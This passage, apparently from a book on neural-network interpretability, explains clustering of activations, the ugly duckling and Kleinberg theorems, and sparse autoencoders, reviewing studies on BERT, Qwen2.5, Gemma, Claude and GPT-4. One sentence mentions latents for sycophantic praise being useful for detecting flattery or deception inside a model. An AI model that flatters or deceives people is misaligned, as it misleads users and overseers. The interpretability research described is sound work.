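Once a researcher has decided what counts as one activation, clustering is the most direct way to carry out Harris's second step, classification, on a network. The researcher must choose a measure of closeness and either the number of groups or a limit on how far apart a group's members can be, but doesn't have to specify what the groups should be about.

### K-means

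K-means needs a set of vectors and a number of clusters, k. It represents each cluster by its centroid, which is the average of its members, and tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

J = Σⱼ Σₓ ‖x − mⱼ‖²

Here mⱼ is the centroid of cluster j, and the inner sum runs over the vectors x in that cluster. J is therefore the total squared distance from the vectors to the centroids of their own clusters. The algorithm begins with k centroids, often k of the vectors chosen at random, and alternates between two steps:

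1. Assign each vector to the nearest centroid.
2. Move each centroid to the average of the vectors now in its cluster.

Neither step can increase J, and there are only finitely many ways to group the vectors, so the assignments eventually stop changing. The final grouping may not have the lowest possible J.

In the two-neuron layer described earlier, the four activations were (0, 0) for an English statement, (1, 1) for a Spanish statement, (1, −1) for an English question and (2, 0) for a Spanish question. Suppose k is 2 and the algorithm starts with its centroids at the two statements. Each question is closer to the statement in its own language, so the algorithm ends with an English cluster and a Spanish cluster, and J = 2. If it starts at the two English activations, it ends with a cluster of statements and a cluster of questions, and J is again 2. Each run finds only one of the two properties,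 and J can't be used to choose between the results because it is the same for both.

If the network stores "this text is a question" three times as strongly, the two questions move to (3, −3) and (4, −2). Separating statements from questions still gives J = 2, but separating the languages now gives J = 18. K-means still separates the languages if it starts with the two statements as its cluster centers. Researchers usually run it from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest J, which makes this outcome less likely.

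### Hierarchical clustering

Hierarchical clustering returns a tree. In the usual bottom-up version, every vector starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. A researcher can then cut the tree at any height. Lower cuts give more, smaller clusters.

Once clusters have several members, the algorithm needs a rule for the distance between them. Single linkage uses the distance between their nearest members. Ward's method merges the two clusters that add least to J, the sum that k-means tries to minimize. For clusters with a and b members and centroids m and m′, the addition is

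ab/(a + b) · ‖m − m′‖²

Different rules can produce different trees from the same vectors, and any of them will produce a tree even from random points. A tree also puts properties in an order. When the question property is stronger, Ward's method first separates statements from questions, then separates English from Spanish within each branch. The tree therefore has no single branch for Spanish, which appears under both statements and questions.

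### Elman's nouns and verbs

Hierarchical clustering produced one of the earliest results of this kind. In the same 1990 paper that used prediction error to find word boundaries, Elman trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate". A program had generated the sentences from templates, such as a human noun followed by a verb of eating and a food noun. The input codes for the 29 words carried no information about their meanings or word classes.

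Elman then recorded the network's internal state, a vector of 150 numbers, for each of the roughly 27,000 words in the text. He averaged the vectors for each of the 29 distinct words and clustered the averages into a tree. The tree divided nouns from verbs. The verbs split by whether they required, allowed or never took a direct object. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, the animates into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Among the inanimates, breakable things and food formed separate groups. Nobody had given the network these classes, although they were all present in the templates.

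In a footnote, Elman reported a warning from Tony Plate that the averaging might have created the pattern. The network's state depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of one class tend to follow the same words, so their average states could be similar even in an untrained network. As a check, Elman clustered all the individual states and found that every occurrence of a word fell in that word's own branch. This is somewhat reassuring, but an untrained network also receives a different code for each word, so its states might group by word too. Clustering the network's states before training would have been a more direct test.

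In another experiment, Elman replaced "man" throughout with a new word, "zog", and ran the trained network without further training. "Zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had occupied. Since the network had never been trained on "zog", the word's position must have come from the words that preceded it.

Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated the analysis with a network that predicted less accurately than Elman's. When they averaged its states by current word, as he had, the nouns and verbs separated poorly. The clusters were much better when they averaged by the word the network was about to predict, or when they clustered the change in state that each word caused. They also clustered words without the network, using the probability of each word following every other word in the text, and got a tree very similar to the one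 from averaging by current word.

They concluded that no optimal clustering exists for the different measures to approximate, because each measure corresponds to a different statistic of the text. The noun and verb clusters are therefore evidence that the network had learned the distribution of the words. Harris could have found much the same classes without a network, so the clusters reveal less about how this network is organized than the tree might suggest.

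### Latent concepts in BERT

Researchers kept using the technique, and *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) cites Elman's work as an early example. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a much larger network, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Dalvi and colleagues wanted to avoid testing only for concepts linguists already had, so they clustered BERT's activations and asked people what the clusters contained.

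They used 250,000 sentences of news but kept only about 210,000 words. They left out function words such as "the", as well as words that occurred only once or more than ten times. If BERT's tokenizer had split a word, they averaged the activations of its pieces. They kept so few words partly because Ward's method needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors. Two standard methods for choosing the number of clusters from the data had given unreliable results, so they set it at 1,000 by hand to avoid very large clusters and clusters with fewer than five different words.

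Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer and judged 243 of them (87%) meaningful. Some clusters were finer than any category in a standard grammar. For example, BERT's activations for decimal numbers formed separate, neighboring clusters for percentages and sums of money. Another cluster grouped "housekeeper" and "nanny" with "moms" and "granny", even in sentences that didn't indicate anyone's sex. A researcher who tested only for parts of speech would have missed this association, which matters if a company uses the model to make decisions about people.

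However, the standard for "meaningful" was generous. Any relation between words counted, including a shared prefix or a common position in the sentence. Annotators also didn't see artificial groups for comparison. Many clusters combined several properties. One contained adjectives with hyphens, and another contained superlatives, which share a grammatical role and the ending *-est*. The clustering doesn't show whether BERT represents such a combination as one property or two.

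Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing categories, counting a match when at least 90% of a cluster's words belonged to one category. About 30% matched a part of speech, rising to 50% when they merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) reports much higher figures. In BERT's last layer, 87% of clusters matched a part of speech, and across four models, 67% to 95% of clusters contained only positive or only negative sentences. Training probably accounts for much of this difference, since a model trained to label parts of speech or sentiment has to separate those classes by its last layer.

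### Clusters in Qwen2.5

A 2026 experiment applied k-means to activations from Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its author collected nearly 25 million activations at layer 20 from 50,000 documents, subtracted the average activation and scaled each vector to the same length. The author then ran k-means with 64 clusters on a random sample of one million activations, and split every cluster in two five times to reach 2,048. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* had already clustered representations from Meta's Llama 2, but the author had found no earlier work that used clustering to discover features in large language models.

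Even the 64 largest clusters were often easy to name, with labels such as adjectives, place names and drug codes. A cluster of nouns split into physical and abstract things, and the physical things split further into objects and spaces. Other splits had no clear meaning. For instance, when the cluster of verbs split, "is", "was", "are" and "be" appeared on both sides. At the finest level, several clusters contained the word "in", including separate clusters for its use after a verb, in medical text and at the start of a sentence.

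To measure how coherent the clusters were, the author showed another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sets of 20 snippets. One set came from a single cluster, and the other had one snippet from each of 20 different clusters. Gemini identified the real cluster about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With latents from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for the same layer, it succeeded about 79% of the time.

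These two figures do not show that clusters are more coherent than latents because, as the author points out, the snippets shown for a cluster were selected far more strictly. Each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidates, and Gemini was shown the 20 closest to the centroid, or roughly the top 0.01%. The SAE had 65,536 latents with about 39 candidates each, so the top 20 included about half of a typical latent's candidates. A fair comparison would sample the same top fraction of candidates from both. The 97% also describes only the snippets closest to each centroid. Most of a cluster's activations lie further out, and their snippets may have less in common.

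The author also used cluster centroids to change what the model wrote. One prompt ended partway through a line of Java code that normally continues with a package from the "java" family. Replacing the last activation with the centroid of a cluster for the token "org", while keeping the activation's distance from the average, made the model continue with packages from the "org" family instead. In another example, a centroid for sentence-final periods made the model start a new sentence after "was". The author gives only these two examples and no success rate over many clusters. Both interventions replace the whole activation, so they resemble swapping one token for another and don't isolate a property within the activation. The author also didn't test whether a different random start would produce the same clusters.

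### Exemplar Partitioning

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an older algorithm, leader clustering, which doesn't need a preset number of clusters. It processes activations one at a time. If an activation is close enough to an existing exemplar, it joins the region of the nearest one. Otherwise it becomes the fixed exemplar of a new region. Rumbelow avoided k-means-style moving averages because they often produced regions that absorbed most of the data. Construction stops when a full batch, usually 16,384 activations, creates no new region.

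The researcher still controls the number of regions by choosing what distance counts as close enough. Rumbelow set this distance at a percentile of the distances between pairs of activations. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the tenth percentile gave 203 regions and the first gave 20,295.

She tested the regions on AxBench, a benchmark of 500 named concepts such as "references to debugging processes and tools". For each concept, she used 144 labeled texts to choose the region that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it, then scored that region on 72 new texts. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept ranks above a randomly chosen text without it, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

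| Method | How it uses the labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One direction per concept | to calculate the direction | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning | to choose among 5,796 regions | 0.937 |
| Classifier that sees only which words occur | to train the classifier | 0.931 |
| SAE | to choose among 16,384 latents | 0.911 |
| SAE | none, uses the latent already paired with the concept | 0.755 |

Rumbelow's regions scored higher than the latents and needed about a thousandth as many tokens to build. That is impressive for such a simple method, especially on a benchmark whose concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE latents. But a classifier that uses only which words occur does almost as well, so much of the benchmark can be solved by recognizing vocabulary, which clusters are good at. The scores also depend heavily on the labels. Using them to search among latents raised the SAE's score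 from 0.755 to 0.911, and Exemplar Partitioning has no comparable score without such a search.

Another test came closer to discovery. Researchers had trained 21 versions of a larger Gemma model to give clues about a secret word without saying it. Rumbelow looked for regions that a trained version's activations reached on the sampled text but the original model's did not. In 17 versions, at least one of these regions had the secret among the four vocabulary tokens closest to its average, and two more versions had a region with closely related words. However, she identified the right region by looking for the known secret. Checking only the two regions with the largest increase in activations would have found it in 13 of the 21 versions.

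Because exemplars never move, the regions depend on which activations arrive first. Rumbelow built dictionaries from the same data in five different orders and matched their regions by the cosine similarity of their averages, where 1 means the same direction. She gave each region a score, log₁₀(nc²), where n is its number of members and c measures how closely their directions align. The highest-scoring fifth of regions had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.83, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the lowest fifth. A researcher can use the score to discard unstable regions after building a single dictionary, but can't use it to determine whether a stable region corresponds to one property.

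Rumbelow states that clustering often won't give each component of an activation its own region. If the activation for a color word has a strong component for the color, a weaker one for the language and a still weaker one for grammatical role, large regions will group the words by color. Smaller regions will divide each color by language, and still smaller ones will divide those groups by grammatical role. The procedure never returns a region for the language alone.

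She demonstrated this with prompts such as "40 (blue) red", using every ordered pair of different colors from red, blue and yellow. A coarse setting gave three regions, one for each final color, and a finer setting gave six, one for each pair. No setting gave a region for "the color in parentheses is blue". In the coarse setting, the second-nearest exemplar indicated the color in parentheses, so an activation's distances to several regions can preserve information that is lost if we only record which region it belongs to. But those distances do not split the activation into a part for each color.

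### Ten properties and 1,024 clusters

The numbers grow quickly. Suppose a network stores ten independent yes-or-no properties along ten directions at right angles, v₁ to v₁₀, each of length 1. An activation is then

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₁₀v₁₀

where each a is 1 if the input has the property and 0 if it doesn't. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible activations. Ten directions are enough to describe all of them, because multiplying x by v₃, for instance, gives a₃ whatever the other nine values are.

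A method that puts each activation in exactly one cluster needs 1,024 clusters to keep these combinations apart. If one of the properties is "this text is Spanish", 512 of those clusters contain Spanish text, and someone has to notice what they have in common. With fewer clusters, at least one must mix different combinations. Two clusters can separate Spanish from everything else, but they lose the other nine properties, and splitting by any of those instead would give the same J. With 20 properties there are 1,048,576 combinations, which is more than the one million activations used to fit the clusters in Qwen2.5. More data or a better search for the lowest J would not help, because the method would still put each activation in only one cluster.

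The properties of real text are far from independent. Past tense applies to verbs but not to prepositions, and a token cannot be both "in" and "org". Ten mutually exclusive alternatives need only ten clusters, and a tree describes them well if they form a hierarchy. This is probably why the clusters in BERT and Qwen2.5 often follow words and word classes. Clustering is therefore a reasonable way to find the main kinds of token, but it is much less suitable for properties that can accompany almost any token, such as the language of a text, its politeness or whether it is true.

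### The ugly duckling theorem

Even where the data do fall into exclusive kinds, someone must choose a measure of similarity. Satosi Watanabe's 1969 ugly duckling theorem shows that counting every property two things share cannot replace this choice. If each possible subset of a finite collection of n objects is treated as a predicate that is true of its members, any two different objects share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² predicates, so every pair comes out equally similar.

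With two swans, A and B, and a duckling, C, there are eight possible predicates: one true of no bird, three true of a single bird, three true of a pair, and one true of all three. The swans share two predicates, the one true of only A and B and the one true of all three birds. The duckling also shares two with each swan, the one true of only that pair and the one true of all three. By this count, the duckling resembles each swan as much as the swans resemble each other.

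Most people wouldn't count "being swan A or the duckling" as a real property. The theorem allows them to exclude it, but logic alone doesn't determine which properties are real. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treats the duckling and the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue" as cases of one general theorem. Roughly, something is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. An emerald examined today is both green and grue, and only a prior preference for "green" gives us a reason to use that word in a prediction.

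Quine (1969) made a similar point about sets. Any two things are both members of any number of sets, so counting the sets they share cannot measure their similarity. Counting shared properties could work only if properties belonged to things that were already similar in some significant way, but that similarity was what he wanted to define. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, calls the conclusion that everything is equally similar absurd and asks which assumption to reject. One option is to hold that only a few predicates correspond to genuine properties. Another is to deny that similarity is a count of shared properties.

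The theorem therefore proves that similarity requires some preference among predicates. Clustering is still possible under this result, because every clustering method has such a preference. Ordinary distance, for example, weights a difference of 1 equally in every neuron. 37steps' *aristotle ugly duckling theorem*, a post on pattern recognition, calls this kind of choice a bias towards the given features, so a good result depends on somebody having a good idea of which features to use.

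Ordinary distance may not be the right choice for a neural network. Suppose the next step in the network multiplies each activation by a matrix. If we stretched the activations threefold in some direction and changed the matrix to compensate, the network would produce the same output for every input. But the distances between activations would change, so k-means could return different clusters. In the two-neuron example, such a stretch breaks the tie between grouping by language and grouping by question. Researchers already make similar adjustments. Rumbelow, for example, subtracts a shared offset from every activation because they would otherwise all look alike.

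### Kleinberg's theorem

Choosing a distance still leaves the question of how to group things that are close. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered any function that takes the distances between a finite set of two or more points and returns a division of the points into clusters. He proved that no such function satisfies all three of these conditions:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the clusters unchanged.
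- Richness: for every possible division of the points, some set of distances makes the function return it.
- Consistency: if distances within clusters shrink or stay the same, and distances between clusters grow or stay the same, the clusters remain unchanged.

Richness implies that the function puts every point in its own cluster for some set of distances d and returns a different division for some other set e. If all the distances in e are multiplied by a number large enough that each exceeds the matching distance in d, scale invariance requires the function to still return the different division. But increasing every distance in d can also produce these enlarged distances. Since every pair of points is in separate clusters under d, consistency then requires each point to stay in its own cluster. The function would have to return two different divisions for the same distances, which is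 a contradiction.

Dropping any one condition removes the contradiction. Kleinberg showed this by varying the stopping rule for single linkage, which repeatedly merges the two clusters whose nearest members are closest.

| Single linkage stops when | It gives up |
|---|---|
| it has a chosen number of clusters | richness |
| the next merge would exceed a fixed distance | scale invariance |
| the next merge would exceed a fixed fraction of the largest distance | consistency |

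It isn't clear that a good method should satisfy all three conditions, and *why i dont buy clustering axioms* (2009) disputes them as requirements. Consistency is easy to doubt. In a cluster of sports words, the football words might move closer together, and the tennis words might too, while the distance between the two sets stays the same. Two groups would then stand out, but a consistent method couldn't split the cluster. K-means violates consistency, and fixing k makes it violate richness too, yet people routinely use it successfully.

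Kleinberg's theorem shows that no method can determine clusters from distances alone while meeting all three conditions, so it is not evidence that activations lack natural groups. A researcher can avoid the problem by specifying something more, such as the number of clusters or a distance at which to stop. Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 clusters because that gave groups of a manageable size, and the Qwen2.5 experiment stopped at 2,048 after five rounds of splitting. Neither number came from measuring which differences between activations affect what the model does.

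## Finding overlapping units with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, describes each activation as a sum of directions, so it needs only ten directions for the ten properties that took 1,024 clusters. Those ten directions were at right angles, which requires a layer with at least ten dimensions. Researchers turned to SAEs because they suspect that real layers use superposition, which means representing far more features than the layer has dimensions.

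### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose that a layer has two neurons but stores three features: "this text is French", "this text is a recipe" and "this text contains computer code". It gives them three directions of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle:

French (1, 0), recipe (−0.5, 0.87), code (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of an activation with one of these directions estimates the strength of the corresponding feature. But the directions overlap (the dot product of any two is −0.5), so each feature that is present also changes the estimates for the other two. Researchers call this interference.

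| Features present | Activation | French reading | Recipe reading | Code reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| French at 2, recipe at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| All three at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network can remove the false readings in the first row with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. A feature that occurs alone then gets exactly the right reading at any strength. But for a French recipe, the French reading is too low and the recipe reading is zero. If all three features are equally strong, they cancel out, so the activation is the same as for a text with none of them, and no method can tell the two texts apart from their activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to show that recovery depends on how many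 features are active at once.

Whether the features can be recovered also depends on the method. Someone who knows the three directions can search for the combination that produced (1.5, 0.87). If at most two features are present, in positive amounts, the only answer is French at 2 and recipe at 1. Mathematicians call the study of such searches compressed sensing. As Shi and colleagues explain, a single linear readout that works for every combination needs a layer whose width grows nearly with the square of the number of features active at once. A search for the sparsest combination can succeed with a width that grows only in proportion to that number, apart from a logarithmic factor.

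Networks can learn such arrangements in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", which have many more dimensions and whose features are unknown.

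Directions can overlap less when there are more dimensions. The Welch bound gives the smallest possible value for the largest overlap between any two directions in a set. It is 0.5 for three directions in two dimensions, as in the example, and about 0.035 for 10,000 directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. A trained network may not come close to that minimum, but there is clearly room for many directions that barely interfere.

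Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. The neurons in the layer that stored Spanish and questions along (1, 1) and (1, −1) were polysemantic, even though the layer had as many dimensions as features and the two directions did not overlap. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tried to get neurons that each respond to one thing by training language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, yet single neurons still responded to several unrelated things, because a neuron that fires in two contexts and spreads probability across their likely next words can reduce the model's error more than a neuron that fires in only one. The researchers therefore left the network as it was and tried to separate its features afterwards.

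### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and gives a strength to every latent in the dictionary. For latent i, the strength is

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the direction that the encoder uses to detect the latent, b is an offset shared by all activations, and cᵢ is a number that can serve as a threshold when it is negative. The decoder then adds up the latents' own directions in those amounts:

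x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training adjusts all these numbers and directions to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over millions or billions of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss, which is zero when the sum reproduces the activation exactly. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the total strength, at a rate set by λ. Each direction dᵢ must have length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

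Suppose that an SAE has learned the three directions from the example, uses them for both detecting and rebuilding, and has b = 0, every cᵢ = −0.2 and λ = 0.4. For the activation (2, 0), the encoder computes readings of 2, −1 and −1, subtracts 0.2 from each, and sets the negative results to zero. The strengths are 1.8, 0 and 0, so the decoder returns (1.8, 0). The reconstruction loss is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.72, for a total of 0.76. The correct strength of 2 would reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty, and therefore the total, would be 0.8. The SAE thus has a lower total loss when it understates the strength, an effect that researchers call shrinkage.

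The encoder handles the French recipe at (1.5, 0.87) less well. It gives strengths of 1.3, 0 and 0, which misses the recipe and produces a loss of about 1.31. The correct strengths of 2 and 1 would have given a loss of only 1.2. The dictionary contains the right directions, but this encoder does not find the best way to combine them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) lists this gap as a separate source of failure that a better dictionary or more data would not necessarily remove.

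Bricken and colleagues deliberately accepted a weak encoder because they worried that a method that solves a new search problem for each activation might be "too strong" and could recover features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder does roughly what one of the network's own layers can do. Their reason is sensible, but Shi and colleagues note that later researchers repeated it and left it untested.

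### Dictionary size and the number of active latents

The researcher chooses the number of latents in the dictionary and, through λ, roughly how many are active on each activation. The researcher can't make either choice by minimizing the loss alone. If there is no limit on active latents, a dictionary that contains the positive and negative direction of every neuron reconstructs every activation exactly. For GPT-2 small this takes 1,536 latents, and they provide no information beyond what the neurons already did. If only one latent may be active, the SAE in effect clusters activations by direction. If the dictionary is as large as the data, the SAE can give each activation its own latent, which is as useless as giving every frame of speech its own cluster.

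Useful settings lie between these extremes, and the results can be sensitive to the exact choice. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test on artificial data made from 128 known directions, in which an SAE that kept 20 latents per input recovered 98.4% of the directions and one that kept 50 recovered 23.4%. With a real network, nobody knows how many latents to keep, or whether one number suits every input. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure to guide these choices but found none satisfactory, so they relied on several signs, including whether the latents made sense to them.

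### TopK, JumpReLU, transcoders and crosscoders

Several later designs change how the encoder selects active latents. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the highest scores on each input and needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, leaves scores above it unchanged, and is trained with a penalty on the number of active latents. Neither design penalizes the latents' total strength, so training no longer pushes the SAE to understate strengths. If four latents score 3, 0.9, 0.2 and −1, an ordinary ReLU keeps the first three, TopK with a limit of two keeps 3 and 0.9, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 keeps only 3.

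Transcoders and crosscoders change what the sum has to reproduce. A transcoder reads the input of a feed-forward step and predicts its output, so it imitates a piece of computation instead of describing one activation. This makes it easier to trace influence between layers. When a later latent is active, an earlier latent's direct contribution to its score is the earlier latent's strength times a number that depends only on the transcoders' weights. That number describes the network only to the extent that the transcoders imitate it accurately. Shi and colleagues cite one published comparison in which transcoders match or beat SAEs on three small models, and another in which they do worse than SAEs at all six layers tested in a Gemma model.

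In a crosscoder, each latent reads from and writes to several layers, so one latent can represent a property that persists across them. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents. With large training budgets, however, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

### The case for the method

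Bricken and colleagues start from the problem that the number of possible internal states grows exponentially with the size of a network, so nobody can understand them one by one. If the states are combinations of independent parts, a person could learn the parts instead. Neurons are the obvious candidates for these parts, but one neuron in their small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

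They set three conditions for a better decomposition. First, people must be able to say when each part is active. Second, they must be able to say what it does to the later computation, and this account must agree with the first. Third, the parts must explain a substantial share of what the layer does. Researchers could then watch for a particular latent while the network runs, or change its strength and get a predictable change in behavior. SAE training uses only the activations, not the network's output, so sensible effects on the output are independent evidence. This is an advantage over judging a dictionary by how well it reconstructs the activations it was trained on.

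Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give a more theoretical account in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They argue that networks trained for classification learn the underlying variables of their data up to a linear transformation, that sparse coding can then separate those variables, and that interpretability tests can check the result. As an illustration, they added a vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the network's activations for a picture of both. However, Shi and colleagues report that the linear theorem Klindt's group discusses assumes as many dimensions as variables. It therefore does not cover superposition, the situation SAEs are designed for.

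The method also worked well before large language models. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment on word vectors in which people tried to spot the word that did not belong in a group. People succeeded 46% of the time with groups from a standard statistical method and 92% of the time with groups from sparse codes.

### Results on small language models

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from the 512-neuron feed-forward step of a one-layer language model. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and they examined one with 4,096 latents most closely.

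Bricken and colleagues' most detailed example is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The latent misses some Arabic tokens, such as several instances of the prefix *al-*, but another latent covers those. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing the latent at a high value made the model produce Arabic script. No single neuron plays the same role, and the one with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of languages other than English. Bricken and colleagues chose this example partly because a program can easily recognize Arabic characters, so it is better evidence of what an SAE can find than of what it usually finds.

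In a broader test, a person scored a sample of latents and neurons that was not cherry-picked. The median neuron scored 0, which means the annotator could not guess what it represented. The median latent scored 12, which means the annotator made a confident, specific guess that also fitted the latent's effect on the output. In another test, the language model Claude used a description of each unit to pick out the tokens that the unit makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing. This gap is smaller, perhaps because Claude also had to write the descriptions.

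Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised prediction error 21% as much as deleting the layer did. With the largest dictionary, the figure was 5.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn against treating the remaining 79% or 94.5% as the share of the model they understood, because not every latent that contributes to a reconstruction is interpretable.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues independently studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have several layers. They had GPT-4 describe each latent from examples, then had a language model use the description to predict the latent's activity on other text. They scored each latent by the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. Latents scored higher on average than neurons, random directions and the directions from two standard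 statistical methods, but the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, one of the statistical methods did about as well, and in the final layer latents scored little better than any of the alternatives. Even in layer 1, the scores of the first five latents in the dictionary ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

They also tested whether latents could change a particular behavior. The model read "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which it should complete with "Bob". They ran it again with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded the latents' strengths, and copied selected strengths into the original run. To move the output toward the second sentence's, they needed to change fewer latents than principal components, a standard set of perpendicular directions. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no advantage, so the benefit came from sparsity and not just from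 having more directions. But the sparser dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately, which limited how close the output could get.

### Larger dictionaries and current tools

Within a year, the laboratories were applying SAEs to commercial models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built dictionaries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The largest had 34 million latents. In a note of the same title, Willison highlighted several latents related to sycophancy, including one for sycophantic praise and another for sarcastic praise. Examples like these made the method attractive to people who want to detect flattery or deception inside a model.

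Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were live, according to Shi and colleagues. The rest were dead latents, which take up space in the dictionary but almost never activate. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, counts a latent as dead if it stays inactive for 10 million tokens. By that measure, 7% of the 16 million latents in its TopK dictionary for GPT-4 were dead. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in a large dictionary can die. With 128 active latents and the same reconstruction error, TopK also disturbed GPT-4's predictions less than the alternatives did, though the researchers were less confident in this result than in their GPT-2 runs.

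Google released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Its documentation says that many latents probably overlap, so a dictionary of 30 million latents would not show that a model has 30 million features.

Work published in 2025 and 2026 puts more emphasis on computation. In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced the cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and helps predict the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. They use these latents to build attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a prompt contribute to an output. The model underlying each graph reproduces the original model's output exactly on the chosen prompt, but only because it includes an error term for everything the latents miss. It also reuses the original model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens matter, without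 explaining them. Ordinary SAEs remain in wide use, and Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of them on language alone.

### Four premises

The step from a trained SAE to a list of the network's readable units depends on an argument with four premises:

1. Features are directions in activation space.
2. Only a few features are active at once.
3. Each active direction means one thing that a person can read.
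4. The sparsest dictionary that reconstructs the activations accurately contains those directions.

If all four hold, finding that dictionary is enough to find readable units. If readability fails, the dictionary still contains directions that the network uses to store information, but people may not be able to interpret them.

There is good evidence that many features are directions, including the Arabic latent and the voicing directions in speech networks. Shi and colleagues cite counterexamples to the much stronger claim that all features are directions, among them the days of the week, which lie on a circle. A network might also follow a rule without storing it anywhere. For example, a chess program can prefer a move because a long search favored it, even if no internal variable represents the reason.

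Sparsity is plausible for properties such as Arabic script, which most text lacks. It is less plausible for "this text is in English", which is true of most tokens in many collections. A latent for English would incur the sparsity penalty on nearly every token, and the SAE can instead put much of the property into the offset b, where researchers who inspect only the latents won't find it.

The premise about the sparsest dictionary depends on conditions that researchers have proved only for particular kinds of data. Reading the strengths of features does not guarantee finding their original directions, and the sparsity penalty can favor a single latent for a common combination of features. Training also does not produce the sparsest accurate dictionary, because the encoder is weak and the result depends on a random starting point, so the dictionary can differ between runs.

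### A direction that works like a loop counter

The premise that units are readable is easy to overlook because the standard examples, such as Arabic script, are readable by design. Some interpretability researchers object that a direction can have a definite function in the network and still mean nothing to a person who reads the text that activates it.

A network that can answer questions about chains of relations, such as "Who is Ann's mother's boss's neighbor?", may have to keep track of how many links it still has to follow. If it stores this number along one direction, that direction is a real unit, since raising the number by one would make the network follow one link too many. But the direction might be most active in the middle of a family history, a file path and a contract clause that refers to another clause. Someone who read those examples without knowing that the network was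 counting links would probably call the direction polysemantic, or give up on interpreting it.

Such a counter is consistent with the theory of superposition. If the third direction in the two-neuron layer carried the counter instead of "this text contains computer code", and the counter were zero on most text, the directions and the interference would stay the same, and few features would be active at once. An ideal SAE would return all three correct directions, but one of them would be unreadable. The readability premise can therefore be false even when linearity, superposition, sparsity and perfect recovery all hold, so it needs separate evidence.

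Elhage and colleagues partly anticipated this. They declined to define features as properties that people understand, on the ground that a network that predicts protein structure might discover some chemical pattern that nobody initially recognizes. Their preferred definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. A loop counter could qualify. (It is even a property of the input in a loose sense, because the network computes it from the input and nothing else.)

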